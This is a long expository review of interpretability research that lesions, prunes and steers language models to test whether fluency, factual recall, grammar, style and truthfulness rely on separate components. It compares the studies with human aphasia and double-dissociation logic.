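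Full curves would be more informative than the point at which each task fails. A researcher could compress a model to many levels by several methods and plot its score on one task against its score on the other. If both tasks depend on one resource, and more of it never lowers either score, every version should fall on a single rising curve, apart from measurement error. Suppose that pruning and quantization both reduce the recall score to 60%, but the score for using the prompt is 85% after pruning and 55% after quantization. One resource could not explain this unless recall no longer changed with it. Even ruling out a single resource would not establish that there are two systems, because in Bullinaria's simulations two kinds of damage to one network can produce the same pattern.

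The most useful finding would be a reversed case, in which compression harms use of the prompt but spares recall, but none of these studies shows a clear one. Jin and colleagues found that pruning 60% of the neuron layers reduced recall accuracy by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention layers, while the two seemed equally important for learning from examples. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing selected attention heads reduced verbatim recall of training text but largely preserved language modelling. Removing random heads from GPT-2-XL reduced recall further, to 330 memorised sequences compared with 473, but perplexity rose from 10 to 147. The randomly pruned model was worse at both recall and language modelling, as it would be if both relied on a single resource and it had less of it.

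Wen and colleagues found that performance in smaller Qwen3 models dropped at least as much on multiple choice as on written answers. This is closer to a reversal, but it comes from separately trained models of different sizes, and the smaller ones may have been worse at both tasks.

Jin and colleagues found that pruning improved OPT-30B's accuracy by 9.7% when the model had to use a made-up answer from the prompt, although pruning generally harmed recall. This may be because a weaker memory of the real answer competes less with the prompt, much as HM's forgetting may have helped him in the card-sorting test. If so, damage to memory alone could lower recall scores while improving scores on using the prompt.

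## Language models damaged on purpose to separate fluency from meaning

To find out whether fluency and meaning depend on different components of a language model, researchers can damage chosen components and look at what the model then writes. Pruning and quantization, by contrast, change weights throughout the model. Several groups have borrowed their tests from the study of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, because its two best-known forms seem to separate fluency from meaning. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out grammatical words but understand relatively well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

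If a language model had separate components for fluency and meaning, damaging the fluency component should produce ungrammatical sentences that still make sense, and damaging the meaning component should produce grammatical sentences that don't.

### Lesions chosen to imitate patients

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, report that targeted lesions can reproduce both Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. They worked mainly with OLMoE, a model in which each layer has 64 blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. They trained one copy further on transcripts of people with Broca's aphasia and another on transcripts of people with Wernicke's. They then ranked the experts by how much they contributed to this training, disabled more and more of them starting from the highest-ranked,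 and gave the damaged models a text version of a clinical aphasia test. The models declined in a more systematic, aphasia-like way than they did after random damage to the same number of components.

This method of choosing experts is questionable because an expert may contribute to imitating Wernicke's aphasia by helping to produce rambling sentences, and removing it should then make the model ramble less. The main outcome was also a single score out of 100 that combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, with anything below 93.8 counting as aphasia. A falling score shows that the aphasia is getting worse but not which type it is. Wang and colleagues did use a classifier to tell the two types apart, but they used it to check the copies trained to imitate patients.

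In 2025, Chengcheng Wang and colleagues published a different method. It zeroes the 1% of weights in each matrix that matter most for predicting healthy speakers' stories, then assigns each lesion to the group of patients whose transcripts the output most resembles. One group will always be the closest match, even if the output resembles none of them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human experts judged the results to be "model scrambles", meaning machine failures unlike any human aphasia.

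### About 2,500 lesions in five small models

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Nathan Roll, Jill Kries, Laura Gwilliams and Cory Shain damaged every layer of five models of about 1 billion parameters. They recorded whichever symptoms appeared instead of trying to produce a particular type of aphasia.

Each lesion targeted one of seven weight matrices in a layer. Four of these belong to attention: the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it brings from them. The other three, the gate, up and down matrices, belong to the feed-forward block, which contains the layer's neurons. The severity of a lesion was the chance that each weight in the target matrix would be set to zero, which was 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The five models have 90 layers in total, which makes about 2,500 lesions.

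Each damaged model answered 20 prompts. These included requests for a story or a description, and tasks such as repeating "catastrophe", saying whether you cut grass with an axe, and picking out an animal with a mane. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marked each of 21 symptoms as present or absent in each answer. The symptoms include unclear meaning, invented words, missing grammatical words, false starts and endless repetition. Gemini scored 112,426 outputs. The main comparisons use 44,527 of them, after duplicates were removed.

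Some single outputs look like a dissociation. When asked to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl, a model without one of its key matrices stayed on topic but kept repeating that the boy was pushing the girl. Without one of its up matrices, the same model wrote grammatical sentences with almost no content: "She has a thing. The boy has a thing."

On average, the two kinds of damage had much more similar effects. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and in 56.8% after attention damage. Roll and colleagues measured the overall difference by squaring the difference for each symptom, adding the squares and taking the square root. This difference was 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), about the same as the typical change of 3.68 points from one severity to the next. It rose to 8.05 points when they removed matrices completely.

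The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the division into feed-forward and attention gave the largest difference. The difference also went in broadly the same direction in all five models. But it is of little use for locating a fault. When a classifier was given the symptoms of one lesion in a model it hadn't been trained on, it told feed-forward from attention damage only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

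### A crossover or a difference of degree

For a crossover, some symptoms would have to be more common after feed-forward damage and others more common after attention damage. Roll and colleagues describe their results in roughly these terms. In their account, feed-forward damage leads to vague content, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention damage disproportionately affects fluency and the forms of words. Their comparison of matched lesions supports only the first half. These are the five largest differences:

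| Symptom | Extra responses after feed-forward damage (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 2.72 | 1.55 to 3.95 |
| Off topic | 1.36 | 0.10 to 2.69 |
| Stock phrases | 1.05 | 0.07 to 2.06 |
| False starts | 0.98 | 0.53 to 1.45 |
| Repetition | 0.86 | −0.39 to 2.08 |

The next three differences go in the same direction. The squares of these eight differences add up to 13.4, and the square of the overall difference is 13.9, so the squares of the differences for the other 13 symptoms add up to about 0.5. Therefore, no symptom can have been more than about 0.7 points more common after attention damage.

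Only unclear meaning and false starts still differed significantly after correction for the number of symptoms. Unclear meaning is a symptom of lost meaning and false starts are a symptom of lost fluency, yet both were more common after feed-forward damage. We would expect this if feed-forward damage were simply a little more severe. In small additional tests, feed-forward damage disturbed the residual stream about twice as much as damage to a key matrix in one model and about 10 times as much in another.

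Roll and colleagues tried to rule out a resource artefact by subtracting each lesion's average symptom rate from the rate of each of its symptoms, which left a difference of 3.21 points. This correction can't exclude the artefact, because a more severe lesion need not raise every symptom equally. If it raised unclear meaning by 6 points and false starts by 2, the average rise would be 4, and after subtraction the lesion would seem to cause 2 points more unclear meaning and 2 points fewer false starts.

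In a better control, they paired each feed-forward lesion with an attention lesion in the same layer that changed the model's predictions and final activations by a similar amount. Across 96 pairs in two models, the symptoms still differed by a median of 27 points. However, each pair compares only two lesions on 20 prompts, so chance alone would produce a sizeable difference. In a separate check with ten symptoms, two random draws of the same partial lesion differed by 13.5 points on average, and lesions to different kinds of matrix differed by 17.3. Comparing pairs of equally strong attention lesions would show how much of the 27 points is due to which component was damaged.

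### Early and late layers

The types of error also depended on the depth of the damage. Unclear meaning and invented words were most common after damage in the first half of the network. Missing grammatical words and endings were most common after damage to the very first layers. False starts, halting phrases and distorted words peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues found this order surprising because meaning seems more advanced than the form of words. They suggest that early layers may process meaning and grammar, leaving later layers mainly to turn the result into text.

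This looks more like a crossover, with early damage affecting meaning and later damage affecting fluency. But the researchers rescaled each symptom between its own lowest and highest rates, so the pattern shows where a symptom peaks, not how often it occurs. On average, a fluency symptom occurred in 1.4% of outputs and a symptom of distorted word forms in 0.2%.

Counting symptoms also undermines the usual argument from a crossover, which assumes that more damage never improves a score. More damage can remove a symptom. If a model writes only "the, the, the", it makes no false starts. Suppose that early lesions are more severe than late ones and that both reduce the same resource:

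| | Resource left | Responses with false starts | Responses with unclear meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late lesion | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Early lesion | 20% | 1% | 60% |

The late lesion causes more false starts and the early one more unclear meaning, although only one resource is involved. Early lesions did cause more symptoms in the actual models, so differences in severity alone might explain much of the pattern across depths. It would be fairer to compare mild early lesions with severe late ones that do the same overall harm.

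Questions with right and wrong answers avoid this problem, because a model that has broken down completely gets them wrong. Roll and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 70 such questions about grammar and meaning. Damaging the gate matrix in an early layer lowered accuracy by 52.5 points on grammar and 30 points on meaning, while damaging the key or up matrix in that layer had little effect. The gate damage impaired both abilities, so it does not separate them.

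### Whether the damaged models resemble patients

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia in the same way. Unclear meaning occurred in 45.2% of the human texts and 14.4% of the model texts, while repetition occurred in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the model texts. In a smaller set scored by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human texts had the combination of symptoms that defines a classic type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 model texts. Within the feed-forward block, damage to gate matrices produced symptoms most like those of Broca's aphasia, and damage to up matrices produced symptoms most like those of Wernicke's, but neither resemblance was statistically reliable. The researchers conclude that some damaged models resemble some patients, but the differences are much larger.

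Many of the models' symptoms did not come from the lesions. On open-ended prompts, symptoms of lost meaning occurred at an average rate of 4.3% in damaged models and 4.4% in undamaged ones. For repetition, stock phrases and drifting off topic, the rates were 33.4% and 32.3%. These models always chose the most probable token, which often makes small models repeat themselves. Of the five groups of symptoms, fluency problems showed the clearest increase, from zero to 1.3%. The symptoms already present in undamaged models don't affect the comparison between attention and feed-forward damage, but they mean that the study is largely comparing patients with ordinary small models.

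Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) report a closer match in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. They used data from stroke patients to build a formula that predicts the location of a person's brain damage from the kinds of error the person makes. They then damaged a model that can name pictures, used the formula to predict a brain lesion from its errors, and compared that prediction with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. The match was better than chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions.

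This result is weak evidence about how the model is organised. If errors predict lesions in people, people with similar errors will tend to have similar lesions. A random generator that made the same proportions of errors would pass the test as well. Fridriksson and colleagues themselves say that the match does not imply a shared mechanism.

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a harder test by asking whether it failed on the same pictures as 88 patients. For six of eight types of response, the model's rates across the 175 pictures correlated with the patients' at 0.32 to 0.50. The correlations were weaker for real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat" (0.11), and for invented words unrelated to the right one (0.08). The researchers had predicted both exceptions because the model has no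 stage that assembles speech sounds.

The correlations may partly reflect pictures that are hard for anyone to name, because they are unclear or show unusual things. The six types of error that matched also aren't quite the ones the theory would predict. They include invented words that sound like the right one, about which the researchers had made no firm prediction. Even so, the correlations are better evidence of a resemblance than matching proportions of errors, because a model could make the right proportion of errors on the wrong pictures.

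### Damage to reading that appears in writing

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* uses a stricter test for specific types of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, two milder types combined, and scrambled model output. They asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. In each attempt, they removed attention heads one at a time until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 0.5, then restored every head that didn't need to be removed. This worked in 54 of 66 attempts, although one model required the removal of 101 heads.

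The researchers then restored the heads' normal activity while the model read the prompt, and disabled them only while it wrote. In 53 of the 54 cases, the answer no longer counted as the intended type. The damage to those heads seems to have had its effect before the model wrote its first word, though the halting answer alone might suggest that the model had lost the ability to produce sentences. Damage during reading can affect every word that follows, because the attention heads keep drawing on what the network computed at each token of the prompt. Knowing which heads are damaged therefore doesn't tell us which step has failed.

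The figure of 53 is less decisive than it sounds, because almost any change had a similar effect. Removing a random direction from the damaged models' activations also undid 50 or 51 of the 54 lesions. A lesion counted as undone whenever the answer lost its label, and most of these other interventions turned the answer into a scramble rather than healthy speech. The opposite experiment, disabling the heads only while the model is reading, would provide stronger evidence about timing. If the same halting answer appeared, it would show that damage at that stage is enough to cause it.

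The lesions did not separate the two types of aphasia either. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too (rank correlation 0.93). On new prompts, the damaged models produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers, though their language was generally worse. The search had found heads whose removal made one particular answer look like Broca's aphasia. Relying on such hand-picked cases is risky, as Plaut found with damaged reading networks.

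The same researchers did find a crossover by another method. They had each model read patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts, took the average difference in its activations, and added this difference to an undamaged model while it wrote. Two experts then labelled the answers to new prompts:

| Model pushed towards | Labelled Broca-like | Labelled Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
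| Wernicke's aphasia | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

This method violates subtractivity because it adds something to a working model rather than removing something. The result is good evidence that the models represent the two styles of speech differently. But it doesn't show that they use separate components for fluency and meaning when they write normally, since a good actor with an undamaged brain can also imitate both kinds of patient.

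### How ablation can mislead

A lesion can disrupt the rest of a model as well as remove a function. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 1% of a model's weights that mattered most across several languages. Its perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Giving every token the same probability would produce a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which is about 150,000 for this model. The damaged model did much worse than that because it confidently predicted the wrong tokens. We can't tell from a collapse like this what the missing weights normally do, because the remaining weights were processing activations that never occurred in training. Zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language did milder and more selective damage.

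One remedy is to replace weights with a typical value instead of zero. Roll and colleagues used the average weight of each matrix and got similar results. But positive and negative weights nearly cancel out in the average, so the replacements were only about 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced. This was a weak check because it was almost the same as setting the weights to zero.

A researcher who doesn't compare targeted damage with random damage may mistake a general effect of damage for the loss of a particular function. Roll and colleagues removed the key matrices from the first 13 layers of one model, which shortened its answers by almost 90%. Removing the same number of weights at random left the length unchanged. But at least one symptom appeared in 80% of answers after the targeted lesion and 83% after the random ones, so the symptom scores hardly distinguished the two kinds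 of damage.

Wang and colleagues also used random damage of equal size as a control. If the targeted lesion has a larger effect than the random damage, the components it targets matter more than average to the model. Showing that they matter for one function in particular also requires a lesion elsewhere that does as much harm overall but impairs a different function.

Other components can also hide the effect of a lesion by compensating for it. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after damage to any single layer they tested. When they damaged several layers at once, the difference between components returned. At a severity of 25%, damage to gate matrices caused repetition in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for key matrices. Other layers may have carried the same information all along, or they may have changed their output in response to the loss,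 as backup attention heads do. Measuring each component's contribution before and after the damage would show which explanation is correct.

Lesions can also test what stable probe accuracy shows about where a fault is. Roll and colleagues found that the accuracy of simple probes changed by less than 2% after attention or feed-forward lesions. The researchers had damaged a particular layer, but someone who saw only the stable probe accuracy and the poor answers might look for a fault in the final steps that turn activations into words.

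### Neurons with one main job

All of these lesions are crude. Removing a whole gate matrix disables thousands of neurons that may do quite different things. Work from 2026 challenges the belief, held by many researchers for years, that single neurons are poor targets because one neuron often responds to several unrelated topics.

Nick Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 90% of neurons in a model with 32 billion parameters have one main job, and that about 7% more have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the figures depend on how weak an activation still counts and on what counts as one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues provide more systematic evidence from another model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They found that most neurons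 have one function that matters far more than any other, though some do have several. Given only a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model makes the name "John" more likely both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel.

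This neuron has a single function but isn't specific to one fact, so removing it could impair the model's recall of two unrelated facts, much as removing a general-purpose transistor could stop a single video game from running. It also doesn't clearly belong to either fluency or factuality, because the model needs the right name both to finish the sentence and to make it true.

A single job isn't necessarily localized, either. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact. Larger models may need changes to even more neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models have to keep active for each token to predict text almost as well as before. That number rose about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to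 the largest, even though the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

The method behind these counts could also miss selective damage. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so a small average increase in error could hide a much larger one on rare facts.

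Clearer neurons would still improve lesion studies, because researchers could choose targets by function instead of by matrix. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) support this use of neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as the features that researchers extract with separately trained networks. Neurons may also help show whether further training has removed knowledge or only its expression. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they studied for making models forget hazardous information appear to hide it instead.

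Han and colleagues' lesions to selected neurons separated grammar from reasoning more cleanly than any whole-matrix lesion has. A similar experiment could test whether fluency can be separated from factual accuracy. In one copy of a model, a researcher would disable neurons that mainly add grammatical words, and in another, neurons linked to a chosen set of facts. The damage would need to be extensive enough that other parts of the model could not compensate. Both copies would then answer the same questions about grammar and about those facts.

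## Shared and separate circuits for grammar, style and facts

Brain damage can destroy nearly all of a person's language and leave much of their thinking intact. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes judging language models on two kinds of competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Speakers use it, for example, to choose "are" after "the dogs in my bedroom", even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Fluency depends mainly on formal competence, while factual accuracy depends mainly on functional competence.

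In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged language models' formal competence in English to be close to human level and their functional competence to be patchy. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but the researchers also suggested that a model that uses language as people do may need mechanisms specialised for formal competence. Developers could build these in, or they could emerge during training.

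The human evidence comes from patients and brain scans. People with global aphasia can neither produce nor understand more than a few words, yet some can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about causes and handle complicated social situations. On its own, this single dissociation could also arise if language needed more of a shared resource than chess does. Brain scans make that explanation less likely. A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do sums, solve logic problems, read computer code or listen to music. If arithmetic used the same areas less heavily, they should still respond a little.

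Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, note that neuroscientists dispute this picture. Some object that it relies too heavily on brain imaging, and others question the division between formal and functional language use itself. Hanna and colleagues take no position on whether the division holds in the brain, but test whether it has emerged in language models.

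### Ten tasks and their circuits

A circuit is a small subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to produce most of the model's behaviour on a task. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five formal and five functional tasks.

| Kind | Task | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
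| Formal | Pronoun gender | Maria said that | she |
| Formal | "Never" or "ever" | The customer that the managers liked has | never |
| Formal | Word categories | Roses are a type of | flower |
| Formal | Plurals of invented words | One trult, then two | trults |
| Functional | Choosing a name | Alice and Bob are in a shop, and Alice gives water to | Bob |
| Functional | Tracking objects | A list of boxes and contents, then "Box F contains the" | apple |
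| Functional | Colours | A list of coloured objects, then a question about one | orange |
| Functional | Later years | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | 43 or more |
| Functional | Capitals | France, whose capital, | Paris |

Each prompt had a corrupted partner that called for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet", which needs "is". To test a candidate circuit, the researchers ran the model on the original prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit its activity from the corrupted one. If the model still favoured "are", the circuit was carrying the relevant information. They measured this as faithfulness:

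faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

Suppose the full model favours "are" by a margin of 4, and the fully corrupted model has a margin of −4. A circuit with a margin of 2.8 then has a faithfulness of 6.8/8, or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues estimated how much each connection affected the score, ranked the connections, and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that reached 0.85. On average, the circuit for verb agreement contained only 0.71% of a model's connections, and the one for colours contained 3.00%.

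### Overlap and performance on other tasks

If formal competence has its own network, circuits for two formal tasks should overlap heavily, and they should overlap very little with circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues divided the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and 0.11 for pairs with one of each. Two circuits of equal size share about 26% of their connections at a value of 0.15, and about 20% at 0.11.

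These values are low but well above chance. Two random circuits that each contained 2% of the connections would overlap by only about 0.01. Unequal circuit sizes also limit how high the overlap can be. Even if the colour circuit contained the whole agreement circuit, their overlap would be only about 0.24.

The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital. Overlap among the three tasks of choosing a name, tracking objects and reporting colours averaged 0.27. Every circuit included all of the model's blocks of neurons, and most of the connections common to all the tasks ran between these blocks. When the researchers excluded these shared connections, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

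The model's need to read the question may not fully explain why functional circuits overlap with formal ones. The functional circuits did not generally contain the formal ones, and two tasks without sentences, symbolic arithmetic and repeating a random token, still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal tasks.

Hanna and colleagues got a different result with a second measure, in which they ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones. Between formal and functional tasks, it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When they grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, all the formal tasks formed one group, and the two capital tasks formed a separate group from the other functional tasks. The formal group was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single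 neurons.

They conclude that these models have no single region for formal language, but that formal circuits resemble one another in what they can do. The evidence for this resemblance consists of small effects. A faithfulness of 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task. That is more than nothing, but far less than we would expect from a shared grammar system.

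The grouping may also reflect features of the tasks other than formality. In three of the functional tasks, the right answer is a word the model can copy from the prompt. The circuit for repeating a random token, which is pure copying, overlapped slightly more with these three than with most other tasks.

The study offers little evidence about fluency and factuality in particular, because only the capital tasks clearly require a stored fact about the world. "Roses are a type of flower" counts as formal because it tests word meaning, but it is also a fact about roses.

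### Why overlap is hard to interpret

Two circuits can have little overlap and still depend on the same component. Suppose one task's circuit runs from the input through head A and block M to the output, and another task's circuit is the same except that it uses head B instead of A. Together the circuits contain five distinct connections and share only the one from M to the output, so their overlap is 0.2. But removing M would destroy performance on both tasks. This could easily happen in the models that Hanna and colleagues studied, since every circuit included every block of neurons. Removing A and B separately would produce a double dissociation, but as with Chater's food allergies, we would be wrong to infer two largely separate systems.

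A circuit's poor performance on another task doesn't show that the two tasks' circuits are mostly separate, either. Suppose two tasks each need ten connections and have nine in common. The circuits share 9 of 11 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.82, but neither can perform the other's task. The search also finds only one sufficient set of connections for each task, and the model may have others.

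High overlap, conversely, can overstate how much two tasks share, because one component can carry different information for each. The overlap measure also counts a connection as shared even if it is vital to one task and marginal to the other. Hanna and colleagues would prefer to weight each connection by its effect, but their estimates were better at ranking connections than at measuring effect sizes.

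### Creativity and factual errors

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, tested for sharing by changing components that matter for one ability and measuring another. To find the components that a Qwen model and a Llama model use to write creative stories, they fixed each attention head, and each quarter of a block of neurons, at its average activity, one at a time, and measured how much less creative the stories became. One of their two creativity measures was surprise, which is higher when the meaning shifts more from one sentence to the next. They then ablated the ten most important components, again one at a time, while the models answered factual questions.

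Several of these ablations improved factual accuracy clearly more than ablating random components did. Asked to name the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*, Llama answered "Greedo", but without one of its heads it correctly answered "Jabba the Hutt". The answers were about as long as before. Perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed, rising from 6.50 to 6.51 in Qwen, so there was no sign of lost fluency. However, Glazer and colleagues highlight only those of the ten components whose ablation improved accuracy more than random ablations did. The result therefore shows only that some components for creative writing also promote factual errors.

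They also computed a creativity direction by subtracting the average activations for ordinary stories from those for unusual stories written with the same cue words. In one model, going from the strongest push away from creativity to the strongest push towards it lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 50.0% to 33.8% and raised the surprise score from 0.058 to 0.083. In the other model, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 44.0% across the same range, and surprise again rose.

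These two extremes are the same model pushed in opposite directions along one line. One is better at facts and the other at creative writing, which would be a crossover if they were two patients. As with HM's card sorting, the usual argument from a crossover fails if increasing a single quantity helps one task and harms the other.

Glazer and colleagues then compared the creativity direction with a hallucination direction, the average difference between wrong and correct answers to trivia questions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. As a control, they used a direction for positive versus negative film reviews. In Llama, this direction was nearly perpendicular to both, but in Qwen its similarity was −0.46 to the creativity direction and −0.39 to the hallucination direction. Such large values for a supposedly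 unrelated property suggest that directions computed this way partly reflect something more general.

If most of the wrong answers were guesses, the hallucination direction may represent the absence of recall rather than falsehood. Inventing a story also involves little recall of facts.

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is part of how these models are built, so reducing factual errors this way will also reduce creativity somewhat. Their ablations support this for some components in two models of similar size. They did not ablate the components that matter most for factual accuracy. Doing so could have shown whether a model can become less accurate without becoming more creative.

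### Style and truth in the same heads

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *StyliTruth*, found a similar conflict between style and truth and then partly removed it. They pushed a 14-billion-parameter model towards the style of Shakespeare, or of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, while it answered questions that invite common misconceptions. Asked which birds can add numbers as well as humans can, the model wrote in Shakespearean English that parrots, magpies and canaries have some talent for it.

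The researchers used probes to find the attention heads most sensitive to style and those most sensitive to truth. Some heads were in both groups. In these heads, the style and truth directions were further from perpendicular than in the rest, so pushing along one was more likely to disturb the other. Between different heads, the two directions were close to perpendicular.

To separate them, Shen and colleagues took the main style directions in each shared head and removed from the truth directions everything that lay along them. They then pushed the model towards both the style and the truth. These are the results for the Chinese novel:

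| | Style score | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 0.004 | 68% |
| Both pushes, without separation | 0.11 | 32% |
| Both pushes, with separation | 0.16 | 50% |

Separation recovered half of the lost truthfulness and also strengthened the style, but the size of the truthfulness gain is uncertain. The percentages match a test of only 72 questions, with 49 good answers before the loss, 23 after it and 36 with separation. If the test was that size, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain would run from about 2 to 34 points.

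The push toward truthfulness also interfered with the style. When the researchers applied the style first and the truthfulness push in a second pass, the style score fell from 0.12 to 0.02, while the share of truthful and informative answers rose only from 33% to 35%.

These results show that two functions can share a location and still be partly separable. Style and truth would overlap on a map of important heads, but the researchers could still adjust them partly independently within the same heads. The researchers made the directions perpendicular by calculation, so this result doesn't show that the model itself represents style and truth separately.

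The calculation may also have discarded a lot of information about truth. Shen and colleagues estimate the loss as the number of style directions divided by the number of dimensions in a head, and call it negligible. But their best results used 64 style directions, and each head in this model has 128 dimensions, so the same formula gives a loss of about half.

### The missing half of a double dissociation

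Fluency is distinct from creativity and literary style. A double dissociation between fluency and factuality would require one copy of a model that writes fluently but gets facts wrong, and another that gets facts right but writes ungrammatically.

Researchers can easily produce the first half of a double dissociation by editing a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still writes well. But a single system could also lose a fact and keep its grammar. Every sentence of the training text provides examples of grammar, while a particular fact may appear only a few times, so a model probably learns grammar first, and Bullinaria's networks were slowest to lose what they had learned first.

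No study found so far shows the second half, or a crossover. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes separate circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency, but does not compare fluency with factual accuracy. Han and colleagues came closer by using lesions to separate grammar from reasoning. Their results don't settle whether grammar is also separate from factual recall, because a model can reason about objects described in a prompt without recalling anything about them from training.

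The second half may be missing partly because it is hard to measure. If a model can no longer form sentences, its written answers will look bad whatever it knows. Single-word answers avoid this problem, because a model may still give "Paris" a higher logit than "Rome" when it can't write a sentence about either. Hanna and colleagues already used tasks of this form. A lesion study could reuse them, disabling the connections found only in the agreement circuit in one copy of a model and those found only in the capitals circuit in another.

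### Where a fact is and where to change it

Even if researchers knew where a model keeps a fact, they might not know where best to change it. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for locating facts. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, the model GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the name "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activity in one part of the network at a time. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the answer that part carries.

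On average, the largest effects were in the neuron blocks of early and middle layers. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such block. For GPT-J, the default is the block in layer 6 of 28.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts how well edits to individual facts work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and tried to replace each with a false one. Many of the facts seemed to be outside the layers that editing methods usually change, but the edits worked anyway. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (correlation −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

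There was little variation for tracing to predict in this test, because the average success score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. Their further experiments, which used four editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, partly answer that objection. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit copied the tracing procedure by adding noise to the name.

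Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing measures where information about the answer is as the model processes a prompt, not where changing the weights will alter the answer.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same gap for truthfulness in general. An earlier study had used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and made the model more truthful by pushing their activations along a truth direction. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that 16 random heads worked much worse, which seems to show that the selected heads are special. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, instead of using a direction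 computed from the activations, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 random single heads, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

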